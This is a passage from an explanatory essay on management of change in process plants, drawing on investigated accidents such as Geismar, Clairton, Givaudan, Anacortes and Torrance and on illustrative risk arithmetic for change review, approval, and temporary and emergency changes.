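The refinery already had a change procedure in 1981. Process engineers were supposed to describe a modification in a technical memorandum and circulate it to a list of approvers. Nobody wrote one for the injection point, and HSE thought the work had "the hallmarks of a 'quick fix'". That description fits the use of a spare vent better than it fits the detailed study that preceded it. The engineers seem to have carefully studied the fouling they wanted to stop but given little thought to the pipe they were altering.

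The connection was only the first of several changes. The refinery documented its later use poorly, but HSE established the following:

- 1995: After more than a decade of continuous injection, staff decided to inject water only intermittently or not at all. They did not put this through a change review.
- 1996: The inspection department wrongly believed that somebody had sealed off the injection point, and assumed that the corrosion had stopped.
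- February 2000: Staff completed a change form to enlarge the orifice that controlled the water flow. They were mistaken about its existing size and actually reduced the flow. The review did not reconsider the effect of the water on the pipe.
- November 2000: A study that ranked equipment by risk left out the injection point, because its coordinator believed that the water supply was permanently isolated. Including it would have trebled the study's factor for thinning.
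- Late 2000 or early 2001: Operators returned to continuous injection, again without a review.

Even without the injection point, the November study rated the pipe as high risk, and the refinery planned to inspect it in July 2001. The bend, which no one had inspected in 20 years, burst in April, and the escaping gas exploded 20 to 30 seconds later. It was Easter Monday, so 185 people were on the site instead of about 800, and nobody was seriously injured. A court later fined the company £800,000 over the accident.

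HSE concluded that a review of the original connection could have identified the corrosion risk. A review might still have missed it, since in February 2000 staff recognised a change but defined it too narrowly. The switches between intermittent and continuous use were harder to recognise as changes than the connection was, because operators only had to turn the water on or off, without buying a part or altering a drawing. Yet the frequency of use was a major factor in the rate of corrosion. The operating manual contained an instruction to start the injection when the unit started, but none to stop it.

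A 1996 HSE audit of the refinery's corrosion control did not prevent any of this. HSE made 12 recommendations but judged the refinery's safety management system well developed.

### Washing valves at Clairton

U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works, near Pittsburgh, bakes coal into coke for blast furnaces and burns some of the gas this releases to heat its ovens. On 11 August 2025 this gas exploded, killing two workers and injuring 11 other people. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026), the explosion happened because workers were cleaning a valve with pressurised water.

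The valve had two parallel gates, which workers lowered to cut off the gas to a row of ovens before maintenance. Residue from the gas sometimes prevented the gates from closing fully. The written procedure for testing valves allowed steam at up to 10 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) and did not mention water. When steam did not work, the site had to delay maintenance or production, so workers began washing the valves with water under pressure. They had done this for at least three years, and one told the CSB that it had "become the status quo".

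On the day of the explosion, a supervisor had arranged for a contractor, MPW Industrial Services, to bring a pump truck. Its pump was a type that keeps pushing water out even when the outlet is blocked, which raises the pressure. The water could drain along the pipe while the valve's gates were open, but the gates trapped it between them as they closed. The valve was made in 1953 of cast iron, a brittle metal, and was rated for 50 psig. CSB could not determine the pressure inside the valve, but found that the pump could greatly exceed that rating. The valve cracked all the way around, and gas escaped into a basement less than 20 feet below occupied control rooms.

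Workers had switched from low-pressure steam to water from a pump that could burst the valve. This was a change under any sensible reading of paragraph (l). To find the hazard, a reviewer would have needed only to compare the pump's maximum pressure with the valve's rating.

CSB, however, makes no finding about management of change. It blames the lack of a written procedure and of a hazard analysis. It also discusses ten elements of process safety, from a CCPS list of 20, that U.S. Steel handled inadequately. Management of change is on the CCPS list but is not one of the ten. None of the OSHA citations that CSB lists are under paragraph (l) either. Calling Clairton a failure of change review is therefore an inference, but a fairly strong one, because a review under paragraph (l) would have had to address both the safety effects of the washing and the need for a new procedure.

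In CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2026), board member Sylvia Johnson attributes the accident to workers "routinely performing a task incorrectly over a period of years". This is a little unfair, because the workers had no written instructions to follow. Managers knew that workers washed the valve, and had approved a procedure for isolating the ovens that mentioned the washing without explaining how to do it. Two weeks before the explosion, 12 people met to plan maintenance that required closing the valve. Their plan did not include washing it, and none of the people who later washed it were at the meeting.

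It is still uncertain whether the law required a change review. That depends on the standard's 10,000-pound threshold for flammable gas and its exemption for hydrocarbon fuels that a site burns only for its own use. In 1992 OSHA advised that coke oven gas could qualify for this exemption. It withdrew the advice in 2013, reasoning that hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen, while coke oven gas also contains nitrogen, carbon monoxide and other substances. Clairton's managers, including the one in charge of process safety management, did not know about the withdrawal.

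After the explosion, U.S. Steel first relied on the 1992 letter and later argued that the system held less than 10,000 pounds of gas. It cited a 2010 calculation of about 7,000 pounds, which left out the connected unit where the works purifies the gas. CSB thought this unit should count because the standard treats connected vessels as one process, and it concluded that the standard "appears to apply". OSHA evidently agrees, because in February 2026 it cited U.S. Steel for violating the standard. The company's position looks weak on this evidence, but it is contesting the citations, and the dispute was still open when CSB reported in August.

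The company's view of the law had affected its safety decisions long before the accident. In 2003 a hazard analysis team recommended studying where buildings stood relative to the ovens and gas pipes. Managers refused, noting that OSHA's rule did not explicitly cover the gas system and that they applied parts of the rule selectively. A firm that believes a process is exempt may never ask whether an alteration to it counts as a change.

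During the repairs, U.S. Steel replaced several of the damaged valves, including the one that had burst, with new cast-iron valves, which CSB calls "in-kind replacements". But the company's engineering documents from the 1990s specified carbon steel for valves of this size and use. If those documents are the design specification, a cast-iron valve fails OSHA's test for replacement in kind, however closely it resembles the old one. Senior engineers told CSB that the company did not maintain or enforce the documents and treated them as guidelines at most. Whether the new valves were replacements in kind therefore depends on which document counts as the design specification, and OSHA's definition does not settle that.

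### Finding changes that nobody reported

People cannot report changes they do not recognise, so a site also needs checks that do not rely on people noticing a change. Most physical jobs begin with a work order, so one check belongs there. The planner does not release the job until somebody has either confirmed that the new part meets a named specification or opened a change review. Purchasing can have a similar check. The stores computer links each stock number to a specification, and a buyer who wants a different model or material must ask an engineer.

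A check on work orders might well have caught the water connection at Humber, because somebody had to install the pipe. At Clairton the equipment arrived on a contractor's truck, so the check would have needed to cover hired services as well as parts. Mundy writes that temporary equipment such as hoses and portable pumps has caused many accidents since Flixborough, and that sites too often neglect changes that do not come from engineers.

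Unapproved changes to control software are easier to prevent and detect. A site can limit editing rights to a few people and require an approved change number for each edit. It can also compare the live settings with the approved copy every night, which would reveal a raised alarm set point within a day, no matter who raised it.

The equivalent for pipes and valves is a walk-down, in which somebody takes the piping and instrument drawings into the plant, traces each line and marks every difference. This is slow, so a site may have to do it one area at a time. A walk-down at Humber could have shown the inspectors that the injection point they thought was sealed was still connected, though it would not have shown how often the operators used it.

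Somebody has to ask the operators to learn that, and specific questions are likely to work best, such as what they do when the written method fails or which valves they open that the procedure does not mention. The standard requires employers to keep operating procedures in line with current practice and certify every year that they are accurate, which gives them a regular occasion to ask. Clairton's workers described the washing openly to investigators and would probably have told anyone who asked. But their supervisors already knew about it and did not see it as a change, so someone outside the job needed to ask. Operators may also not remember clearly when a practice changed. At Humber, they gave HSE confused accounts of when the injection had been continuous, which a simple log would have settled.

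### How wide to set the trigger

A site can miss fewer changes by requiring a form for almost every job, but reviewers then have less time for each form. Someone who has approved forty harmless gasket replacements in a week may not read the next form closely. Mundy warns that an inefficient process can delay safety improvements and lead people to bypass it. A narrower rule is easier to remember and leaves time for a proper review, but it relies more on the judgement of the person who first decides whether a job counts as a change.

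The trade-off can be put simply. Let *c* be the share of hazardous changes that reach a reviewer, and *d* the chance that the reviewer then spots the hazard. Review finds a share of

*hazards found = c × d*

Suppose, for illustration, that a narrow trigger catches 70% of hazardous changes and unhurried reviewers spot 80% of the hazards in them. Review then finds 56% of all hazards. A wide trigger that catches 95% of hazardous changes does better as long as reviewers still spot more than 59% of the hazards in them. On these figures, a wide trigger is worth having even if it makes reviewers considerably less careful.

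A site can also separate reporting from full review. Staff report nearly everything, and an engineer spends a few minutes on each report, records why any replacement is in kind, and sends the rest for full review. This seems better than either extreme, because a wrong decision leaves a record, so somebody can find and correct it. But its success depends heavily on how far the engineer looks beyond the item on the form. At the Humber refinery, a form from February 2000 drew reviewers' attention to the injection point 14 months before the pipe burst. The form also confirmed that the refinery's records of the water system were wrong, but nobody saw why that mattered.

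## Reviewing the hazards and approving the change

Once somebody recognises a change, the firm has to work out what could go wrong and decide whether to go ahead. US law sets minimum requirements for this review but leaves the method to the firm, so most practical detail comes from industry guidance.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A plant heats a liquid in a closed vessel connected by an open pipe to a tall column. The only relief valve, on top of the column, protects both. Deposits build up in the vessel, and the whole unit has to stop while workers remove them. An engineer proposes fitting a valve in the connecting pipe so that workers can shut off the vessel and clean it while a second vessel keeps the column running.

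### The request

The engineer first writes down the technical basis for the change. Under the Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI Process safety management framework element 12* (2015), the request should state what will change, and what and whom the change will affect. The new valve's size, material and pressure rating are easy to describe, but the engineer can determine its effect on the vessel only by tracing the pipe all the way to the relief valve. A marked-up drawing of the whole route therefore shows reviewers more than a data sheet for the valve.

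Requests often go wrong before design work begins. A common mistake, according to *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* (Mundy, 2024), is to choose a solution without fully studying the problem and the alternatives. Here the problem is the deposits, and the plant might be able to filter the liquid instead. If reviewers find a fault in the valve after weeks of design work, the process has to start again, which discourages everyone from looking for faults.

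### Choosing a method of review

The firm then decides how closely to examine the change. The Energy Institute recommends that firms write criteria for classing changes as high or low risk and have a competent person approve each classification. HSE advises firms to base the level of HAZOP on the degree of hazard, the extent of the change, the worst accident it could cause, and any earlier HAZOP of the same equipment. Someone other than the HAZOP chairman should make this decision, presumably so that the person who would run the study does not also decide whether to hold it.

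Three methods are common:

| Method | How it works | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Reviewers answer fixed questions about familiar hazards | The list omits the hazard, or reviewers tick boxes without checking |
| What-if study | A team asks open questions, such as "What if someone closes this valve while the vessel is hot?" | Nobody thinks of the right question |
| HAZOP | A team works through deviations such as "more pressure" | The team misunderstands how the plant runs, or the design changes after the study |

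A HAZOP is the most thorough of the three, but it can occupy several specialists for days, so a firm cannot hold one for every change. When a firm sorts changes by risk before reviewing them, a wrong label tends to go uncorrected. If someone classes the new valve as low risk because it is an ordinary valve, the change gets a brief review, which is the least likely to reveal the mistake. It helps to base the label on the worst accident that could follow if the safeguards failed, which for this valve is a burst vessel.

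### Who sits on the review

For high-risk changes, the Energy Institute recommends independent reviewers who together cover operations, maintenance, process design, training, safety and line management. A site can set up a standing "safe operations committee" to do this. For low-risk changes, a suitably competent line manager can review the assessment alone. Mundy also wants the risk assessment team to be sufficiently independent of the person proposing the change.

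The mix of reviewers matters because each person may know only part of the hazard. In the example, a process engineer knows that the column's relief valve also protects the vessel. An operator knows that a cleaned vessel may stand idle for months beside a hot supply line. A maintenance worker knows that large valves leak, so an idle vessel may slowly fill with liquid. None of these facts is alarming alone, and if the three people read the form separately, each may approve it. A meeting gives them a chance to put the facts together, provided the firm chooses attendees for what they know and not for who is free that day.

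### What the new valve does to the risk

The reviewers then estimate how much the change adds to the risk. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that something overheats the vessel 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond in 1 case in 10, and the relief valve fails to open in 1 case in 100. The vessel ruptures only if all three things happen, so if the failures are independent, the expected rate is

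*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 ruptures a year*

or one in 10,000 years. Now the plant fits the new valve, and in 1 case in 10 somebody has wrongly left it closed. The relief valve cannot help in those cases, and in the other nine-tenths it can still fail as before. The chance that the vessel gets no relief is therefore

*0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.109*

and the rupture rate becomes

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.109 = 0.00109 a year*

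or about one in 920 years. The risk has risen elevenfold, although nobody has touched the relief valve and it would still pass every test.

Nearly all of the 0.109 comes from the closed valve, so a better relief valve on the column would make little difference. Even if staff left the new valve closed in only 1 case in 100, the rupture rate would be about double the original. The true figure could also be higher than calculated, because a tired or hurried operator may both leave the valve closed and miss the alarm.

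The plant could lock the valve open with a car seal, a device that stops unauthorised people from moving a valve, or fit the vessel with its own relief valve. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) cites generic failure rates from CCPS of 1 in 10 for car seals and 1 in 100 for spring-operated relief valves. On those figures, a car seal would leave the risk at about eleven times the original level, while a relief valve on the vessel would bring it back to the original level or lower.

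The new valve is strong enough, so checking its strength will not reveal the hazard. To find it, reviewers have to ask whether every vessel still has an open path to a relief valve in every state of the plant, including cleaning and standby. A HAZOP team should reach this question when it considers the deviation "more pressure", provided that someone checks whether the relief valve listed as the safeguard is still connected to the vessel. Reviewers using a checklist will be prompted to ask it only if someone has already included it.

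### Who may approve it

Mundy recommends matching the seniority of the approver to the risk that remains after the safeguards. The approver should not be the engineer who requested the change. That engineer already believes the change is safe, so their second signature adds no information, and they may have a budget or deadline that depends on approval.

Separating the two roles helps only if the approver looks at the evidence. Suppose the engineer and the approver would each overlook a given hazard 1 time in 5. If they judge independently, both will overlook it 1 time in 25, but if the approver signs because the engineer is usually right, the hazard will still be missed 1 time in 5. Adding more signatures may not help, because each person can assume that another has checked the relief system. Some firms use a database that accepts signatures only from people with the right competence, but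 it cannot detect whether they have read the file.

An approver can be independent of the requester and still have an interest in production. The Energy Institute leaves the decision on a high-risk change to a line manager with delegated authority, who may well be responsible for output. This is defensible because the manager can pay for safeguards and is answerable for the result. But it works badly if a new valve has been delivered and the shutdown booked before the manager receives the form, because refusing the change is then expensive.

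The approver can accept the proposal, send it back for better safeguards or reject it. The Energy Institute recommends recording rejected changes in the same register as approved ones. Otherwise another engineer may propose the same change years later without knowing why it was rejected.

### Conditions, start-up and closure

An approver might accept the new valve on condition that the vessel gets its own relief valve and that the operators get a new procedure. Each condition needs an owner, a deadline and somebody to check the result. It must be clear from the deadline whether the work has to be complete before start-up, because a relief valve installed a month after start-up does not protect the vessel in the meantime. This process usually fails when the owner reports the job finished and a clerk marks it complete without anyone inspecting the work.

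The approved design may change again during construction, for instance if the specified relief valve is out of stock. The Energy Institute wants the firm to assess and approve such changes like any other.

HSE advises that only authorised staff should amend operating procedures, and that representatives of several departments should approve them. In the example, operators need to learn that they must open the path to the column before turning on the heat, and why. An email announcing the new valve would not teach them this. The drawings also need to show the valve.

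At the pre-startup safety review, somebody should take the marked-up drawing into the plant and trace the path from the vessel to its relief valve. People can complete the review form at a desk, but they then can't check whether the drawing matches the installed piping.

After start-up, the change stays open until staff have finished the permanent drawings, the spare parts list and any remaining conditions. The last stage of HSE's HAZOP sequence is a safety audit after a few months of operation. In the example, an auditor could count how often operators had left the valve in the wrong position. If they had done so 3 times in 10, the reviewers would have to redo their calculation.

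### The reboilers at Geismar

Williams made a very similar change at its olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, which produced ethylene and propylene. One column separated propylene from propane. Two heat exchangers called reboilers heated the column. Hot water ran through tubes inside each reboiler and boiled the propane in the surrounding shell. In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran at once and no valves separated them from the column, so the relief valve on top of the column protected them too.

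Oily tar in the water gradually clogged the reboiler tubes, and the column had to stop for cleaning. Williams found that the column could run on one reboiler, and in 2000 the company's managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including the two reboilers. Williams installed the valves during a shutdown in January and February 2001. From then on, one reboiler ran while the other was kept clean on standby, behind closed valves that also cut it off from the relief valve.

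The situation at Geismar was worse than the invented example, in which someone leaves the valve closed by mistake in 1 case in 10. The standby reboiler's valves were closed on purpose, so it never had pressure relief. With the same illustrative figures for overheating and operator response, the rupture rate would be 0.01 a year, a hundred times the original rate.

Williams also did its paperwork in the wrong order. It held the pre-startup safety review on 1 February, but did not begin the change form until 2 March, when the plant was already running with the new valves. Managers approved the form on 6 April. Six departments had worked through its checklist, and CSB found four important errors in their answers:

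- They said the valves did not need car seals to hold them open. The checklist mentioned no other protection against overpressure.
- They said existing operating procedures were adequate. The only relevant one was a generic procedure from 1996, which assumed that the process fluid was inside the tubes. In these reboilers it was in the shell.
- They said the change did not need a process hazard analysis.
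- They said the equipment met all the applicable codes, or that the question did not apply.

The CSB concluded that the reviewers had concentrated on documents and maintenance for the new valves and paid too little attention to the rest of the process. The start-up review was no better, because managers approved its 21-question form without answers to the questions about hazard analysis, operator training, and whether staff had sealed open the valves leading to relief devices.

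### Twelve years of further reviews

The plant had several more chances to find the hazard. Later in 2001, a hazard analysis team considered what would happen if somebody closed the reboiler valves when they should be open, and predicted only a minor process upset. The team did notice that the drawings left out the new valves and asked for a correction.

The next team, in 2006, recognised that the reboilers might lack adequate relief and "could overpressurize". It recommended that Williams consider locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. Williams marked this action complete in January 2010, but staff had sealed open a valve only on the running reboiler. The team's facilitator had wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. CSB thinks the recommendation probably confused the people who carried it out, because it is unusual to leave an idle reboiler open to the process.

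Fitting the seal was itself a change, but nobody carried out a change review or a start-up review for it. Either review might have led someone to inspect both reboilers.

In 2008 an outside engineer studying the plant's relief valves found the same gap and emailed a Williams project engineer about it. Williams took no separate action because it expected the seals from the 2006 recommendation to solve the problem. The 2011 hazard analysis team then relied on the tracking system, which listed that recommendation as complete. The team recorded seals on both reboilers as an existing safeguard, rated overpressure as "improbable", and asked for the drawing to show the seals.

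In May 2012 the employee who kept the engineering records checked the list of seals, saw that it covered only the reboiler in service, and added a note saying so to the drawing. Williams closed that action too. For the last year before the explosion, the drawing correctly showed that only the valve on the reboiler in service was locked open, but nobody treated this as a warning.

By June 2013, Reboiler B had been on standby for 16 months. Propane had entered its shell, perhaps through leaking valves or one that somebody had opened by mistake. The shell had no pressure gauge, so nobody knew. On the morning of 13 June, the flow of hot water through the other reboiler dropped, and an operations supervisor went to find out why. At 8:33 am he probably opened the hot water valves on Reboiler B, although CSB could not establish why. The propane heated up and expanded but could not escape. About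 three minutes later the shell burst at a pressure of at least 674 psig, more than twice its rated 300 psig, and the propane ignited.

An operator died at the scene and the supervisor died the next day. Another 167 people reported injuries, all but three of them contractors. About 800 contractors were working on an expansion of the plant at the time.

### Skipped reviews and paper reviews

Williams skipped the change review for the car seal. It reviewed the valve change only as paperwork, after the fact and with wrong answers. These failures need different remedies. Stricter checks on work orders would reduce skipped reviews, which keep hazards from reaching a reviewer at all. But like requiring review for a wide range of changes, stricter checks could lead to more reviews done only as paperwork, in which reviewers are less likely to spot hazards.

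A review that exists only on paper can also mislead people for longer than a missing one. An auditor can find a missing form by comparing finished jobs with the change register, but a signed form suggests that somebody competent has considered the hazard, so later reviewers have less reason to look again. The false "complete" in the tracking system had this effect at Geismar in 2011.

A late review is also weaker because it comes after the decision to make the change. In January 2001, a reviewer who saw the hazard could have delayed the installation until the reboilers had relief valves, but by April that reviewer would have had to ask managers to stop a running plant.

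Doing the review on time might not have been enough. CSB calls a formal hazard analysis the best opportunity to find the problem during the change review, but the team that did one later in 2001 asked about this valve and got the answer wrong. The plant needed a reviewer who would work through the question as far as the pressure in a closed shell.

After the explosion, Williams put a relief valve on the shell of each reboiler. It also began having a team discuss each change form in a meeting instead of passing the form from desk to desk. An employee told CSB that under the old system a reviewer with a question had to track down whoever had seen the form, whereas in a meeting one person's answer often prompts another question. This is one employee's impression, though CCPS also favours team reviews. Meetings don't guarantee a sound review, since the team that did the 2006 hazard analysis met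 and still misunderstood how the reboilers ran.

### Lost knowledge at Givaudan

A more recent accident involved both kinds of failure. On 12 November 2024 a reactor exploded at a caramel colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers and seriously injuring three. Givaudan had bought the factory's owner, D.D. Williamson, in 2021. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) traces the explosion partly to change reviews that the factory had not finished or had never done.

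In 2012 D.D. Williamson tested the ingredients of one product and found that heating them in a closed container could cause a reaction that raised the temperature and pressure dangerously. In 2013 the company fitted larger relief valves to Reactors 3 and 4, which made this product. The change form for Reactor 3 included an action to update the HAZOP, but nobody filled in the boxes for the action taken and the completion date. Reactor 4 had no change review. The factory never did another hazard analysis of its first four reactors, so knowledge of why the valves were larger was gradually lost as staff left.

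In 2021 the factory added Reactors 5 and 6. This time a change review correctly identified the need for a process hazard analysis, but the factory decided not to do one because the design copied Reactor 2, which still had a small relief valve. The factory had no record of how that valve had been sized. Copying Reactor 2 could not show that its design was safe, and nobody on the design team knew about the 2012 tests.

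In 2024 the valve that normally vented gas from Reactor 6 failed in the closed position. The sugar inside began to decompose faster than the cooling system could control, and the relief system was too small to vent the gas this produced. The CSB calculated that the relief system needed to be four times larger. The valves on Reactors 3 and 4 had openings only about two and a half times as large as Reactor 6's, so copying them would probably not have been enough. The designers needed the test results and the reason those valves had been enlarged, which might have led them to calculate a suitable size.

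Neither OSHA's nor EPA's process safety rules covered the Louisville factory, so its change policy was voluntary. CSB argues that coverage would have given the designers better opportunities to learn of the hazard. Geismar is a reason for some caution, because the rules applied there and Williams still reviewed its valves badly. But the hazard analysis that the rules require every five years did reveal the problem in 2006. The Louisville factory had a policy of assessing its hazards every year, but had put nobody in charge of making sure this happened.

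## Temporary and emergency changes

A temporary change is one a firm plans to reverse, such as a clamp on a leaking pipe, a hired pump or a silenced alarm. Reviewers approve a change for the conditions and period they have in mind, and a temporary change may outlast that period. An emergency change is too urgent for the normal review, so staff may make it before any reviewer has seen it. UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, notes in an audit checklist that emergency changes typically arise outside office hours.

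OSHA's standard has no separate rules for temporary or emergency changes. An employer must address the "necessary time period" for any change before making it, but the standard sets no maximum and does not specify what should happen when the period ends.

### Why temporary changes last

People who propose a temporary change often argue that it needs less review because it will be there for only a few weeks. The argument has some force. Suppose a clamp has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year. Its chance of failing in four weeks is about

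*0.01 × 4/52 = 0.0008*

or 1 in 1,300. If the clamp stays for three years, the chance rises to about 3 in 100, which is 39 times as high, and nobody has reviewed that risk. The true figure is probably worse, because bolts loosen and the pipe under the clamp keeps corroding. The argument also fails when the danger comes from an event and not from the passage of time. A pipe that cannot withstand a start-up is no safer for being temporary if the plant starts up this week.

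Once a temporary change works, few people have a reason to remove it. Removal may require a shutdown, the original problem no longer seems urgent, and whoever arranged the change may have moved to another job. *Auditing MOC* (2018), a summary of a conference talk based on audits of change reviews, warns that a change approved for a short time may not be appropriate indefinitely. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* reports that refinery inspections found some employers had set no time limit for temporary changes and others had not kept to theirs. Some had not reviewed temporary changes at all, such as the use of a shed or break area as a control room.

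A fire at an unnamed plant shows both problems. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) described it in *Manage Temporary Changes!* (October 2012), published in its bulletin for plant workers, *Process Safety Beacon*. A filter on a pump's inlet kept clogging, so staff wanted to see the pressure there from the control room. To save time, they attached a pressure transmitter to the existing gauge's connection, using light tubing because the installation was temporary. They did not review the change or follow the relevant engineering standards.

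The plant later fixed the clogging but left the transmitter in place, although it was no longer needed. The pump shook the tubing, and the gauge on the end swung back and forth. About three years after the installation, the tubing broke. Material at 360°C leaked out and caught fire, and the fire destroyed the plant. AIChE compares the case with the Flixborough bypass, another temporary pipe that nobody had reviewed or properly supported. It advises analyzing temporary changes as thoroughly as permanent ones.

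### Expiry dates, owners and extensions

An expiry date stops a temporary change from becoming permanent by default. Marsh's *Management of change* (2022), a guide from an insurance broker, recommends that when the date arrives, the site extend the change after a proper review, convert it to a permanent change, or restore the original condition. Ideally the date is based on how long the change will remain safe, such as how long a clamp can resist corrosion. People can evade the control by choosing a distant date, or by writing "until the next shutdown", since shutdowns are often postponed. The date also has no effect if nobody checks it, so UKOPA's checklist includes a question about whether the site has a tracking system.

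Each temporary change, like each condition on an approval, needs a named owner who must act when the date arrives. Marsh says the owner should remain responsible until the plant is back to its original design and the paperwork is complete. This control usually fails because the owner leaves and nobody takes over their open changes. A site can guard against that by requiring departing staff to hand over each open change to a named successor.

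The removal of temporary equipment needs a physical check, because someone may disconnect a hose and report the job finished but leave behind the valve and stub of pipe it was attached to. OSHA quotes CCPS advice that the procedure should include a way to confirm that removal happened within the approved time. AIChE also recommends a new change review for the removal, presumably because staff or other equipment may have come to depend on the temporary part.

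A site can make a temporary change permanent instead of removing it, but doing so properly requires a new review against the standards for permanent equipment. Crossing out "temporary" on the old form is an easy way to evade that review. The original reviewers may have accepted a clamp, for example, because an operator would inspect it every shift, and those inspections are unlikely to continue for ten years.

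Extensions are the hardest of these controls to apply rigorously. Reviewers should check afresh whether the equipment has deteriorated, whether the plant around it has changed, and why the permanent repair is late. The approver may sign simply because nothing has gone wrong so far, but that is weak evidence that the equipment is safe. A clamp with a 1 in 10 chance of failing each year, ten times that of the clamp above, would still survive its first six months about 95 times in 100. One remedy is to send each further extension to a more senior manager, who can also fund the permanent repair.

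### A short route for emergencies

Waiting for a full review can be dangerous, as when a pipe starts leaking at night. An emergency procedure lets staff act after a brief review by people who are available immediately. Without one, staff must either wait while the leak grows or act without any review.

CSB's safety bulletin *Management of Change* (2001) quotes 1989 CCPS guidance that a request to depart from normal practice should cover the planned deviation, the reasons for it, the hazards, the control measures and the duration. The guidance also calls for approval at a level of management that suits the risk, and for a written record so that everyone affected knows exactly what the approval allows. For a simple job, the document could fit on one page, and a shift supervisor could go through it with an engineer by telephone. Marsh recommends that, at plants that run around the clock, staff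 who work normal office hours fully review each emergency change within a few days. These reviewers should have the authority to reverse the change.

A common misuse of the emergency route is to call a job an emergency because someone planned it late. The follow-up review may also never happen, or may become a formality because the plant is already running, as the late review did at Geismar. It helps with the first problem if the supervisor asks, before using the route, what would get worse if everyone waited for the engineers to arrive. If waiting would only delay production, the change can go through the normal review.

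### The coke drum at Anacortes

The Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, had a delayed coker, a unit that converts tar-like oil into lighter fuels and leaves a solid called coke. The coke collects in drums several storeys high. Operators normally cool a full drum with steam and then water before they open it and cut out the coke.

A storm cut the refinery's power on 24 November 1998, when one drum was about 7% full. The power returned after two hours, but the refinery took another ten hours to restore its steam supply. By then the oil in the inlet pipe had begun to solidify, and operators could not get steam into the drum by the usual route.

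The refinery had faced a similar situation in 1996. Staff cooled a partly filled drum with water, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal investigation recommended a written procedure for partly filled drums, but nobody finished writing one.

The process supervisor in 1998 remembered the earlier incident and told the night shift to let the drum stand without adding water. The next morning, he and the operators met without any engineers to decide how to empty it. The bottom flange felt cool, and the temperature sensors on the outside of the drum read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (427°C) for a typical full drum. The group concluded that they could safely open the drum if they first injected some steam.

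As a precaution, they kept the number of people near the drum to a minimum, and the workers removing the bolts wore breathing apparatus because the tar might give off toxic vapour. But these measures did not address the danger of fire. When an operator lowered the bottom cover, hot vapour rushed out and ignited. The fire killed the supervisor, an operator and four contractors, about 37 hours after the power failure.

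Only the material next to the wall had cooled. It insulated the core, where the remaining heat continued to break down the oil and produced a pocket of hot, pressurised liquid. According to CSB, a heat transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool. A rough version takes one line. In a time *t*, cooling penetrates a solid to a depth of about

*depth = √(α × t)*

where *α* measures how quickly heat spreads through the material. With an illustrative *α* of 2 × 10⁻⁷ m²/s, the cooling would have reached about 16 centimetres into the mass in 37 hours. It would need about eight weeks to reach a metre. The cool flange and the low readings were therefore what one would expect even if the core was still dangerously hot.

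The CSB concludes that a change procedure must cover abnormal situations and departures from normal operating conditions, as well as new equipment. To recognise such departures, operators need written limits for ordinary tasks. According to the bulletin, the accident could have been avoided if a team with experience of operations, safety procedures and engineering calculations had managed the change. This is plausible, though someone on the team would have had to be willing to doubt several measurements that agreed with one another.

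The bulletin also finds that the situation was not an emergency that required a rapid decision, so an emergency route would have been wrong. The supervisor had already left the drum overnight, which showed that the work could wait.

Bringing in technical staff is not always enough. The bulletin's other case is a detergent chemicals plant in Baltimore, where sludge blocked a reactor in October 1998. A chemist and an engineer tested the sludge, made some calculations and recommended dissolving it with water, although the sludge reacted with water and gave off heat. They went home after the reactor temperature reading settled, not realising that the sensor was in a stagnant pipe. Two supervisors then agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam, but the one-line instruction for the night shift did not make clear that the burst should be short. The night shift injected steam continuously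 and the reactor exploded, injuring four people. A written emergency approval with a stated duration might have prevented that misunderstanding, but not the errors in the original plan.

### The reused permission at Torrance

ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had a procedure called Variance for approving departures from its safety rules. The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how managers wrote a variance in 2012 and reused it in February 2015.

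The refinery's catalytic cracking unit used hot powdered catalyst to turn heavy oil into petrol. In one part of the unit, air burned the used catalyst clean, and the exhaust gas then passed through an expander and a dust filter that produced sparks, so the refinery had to keep oil vapour out of the air side. When the unit was on standby, the refinery relied on catalyst piled up on a closed slide valve to plug the way through, and on steam to keep the pressure in the reactor higher than in the column that held the oil vapour.

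In 2012 the expander would not restart after a power cut, and staff wanted to go inside it. The normal rules required them to block the inlet pipe with a metal plate, but this meant removing a section of pipe, which managers considered more dangerous. The Variance allowed them to rely on a closed valve instead. Engineers had discussed the need for both a closed slide valve and catalyst on top of it, but the document required only the closed valve. It also set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour without any analysis to support that figure. The job went ahead without incident.

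The expander failed again on 16 February 2015, and the next day a group of managers and maintenance staff decided to reuse the Variance. The unit was in a different condition this time:

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam flow up the reactor's inlet pipe | About 7,000 lb/hour | About 7,500 lb/hour |
| Pressure from catalyst above the slide valve | About 5 psi | None |
| Pressure in the column | About 4 psig | 9–10 psig |
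| Time since the refinery had replaced the valve | 3–4 years | 6 years |

Erosion had opened a gap of about 16 square inches in the valve, so the catalyst drained through it. The column pressure was higher because a heat exchanger was leaking light oil into the column's circulation. The refinery had planned to clean and inspect that exchanger in September 2013, but postponed the work to June 2015 because its isolation valve would not close.

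One manager took the Variance to five others individually for approval. None of them considered whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012, and nobody analysed whether the old safeguards were still adequate. In 2012 engineers had compared pressure readings to confirm that the catalyst plug was there. The same readings were available in 2015, but managers did not check them.

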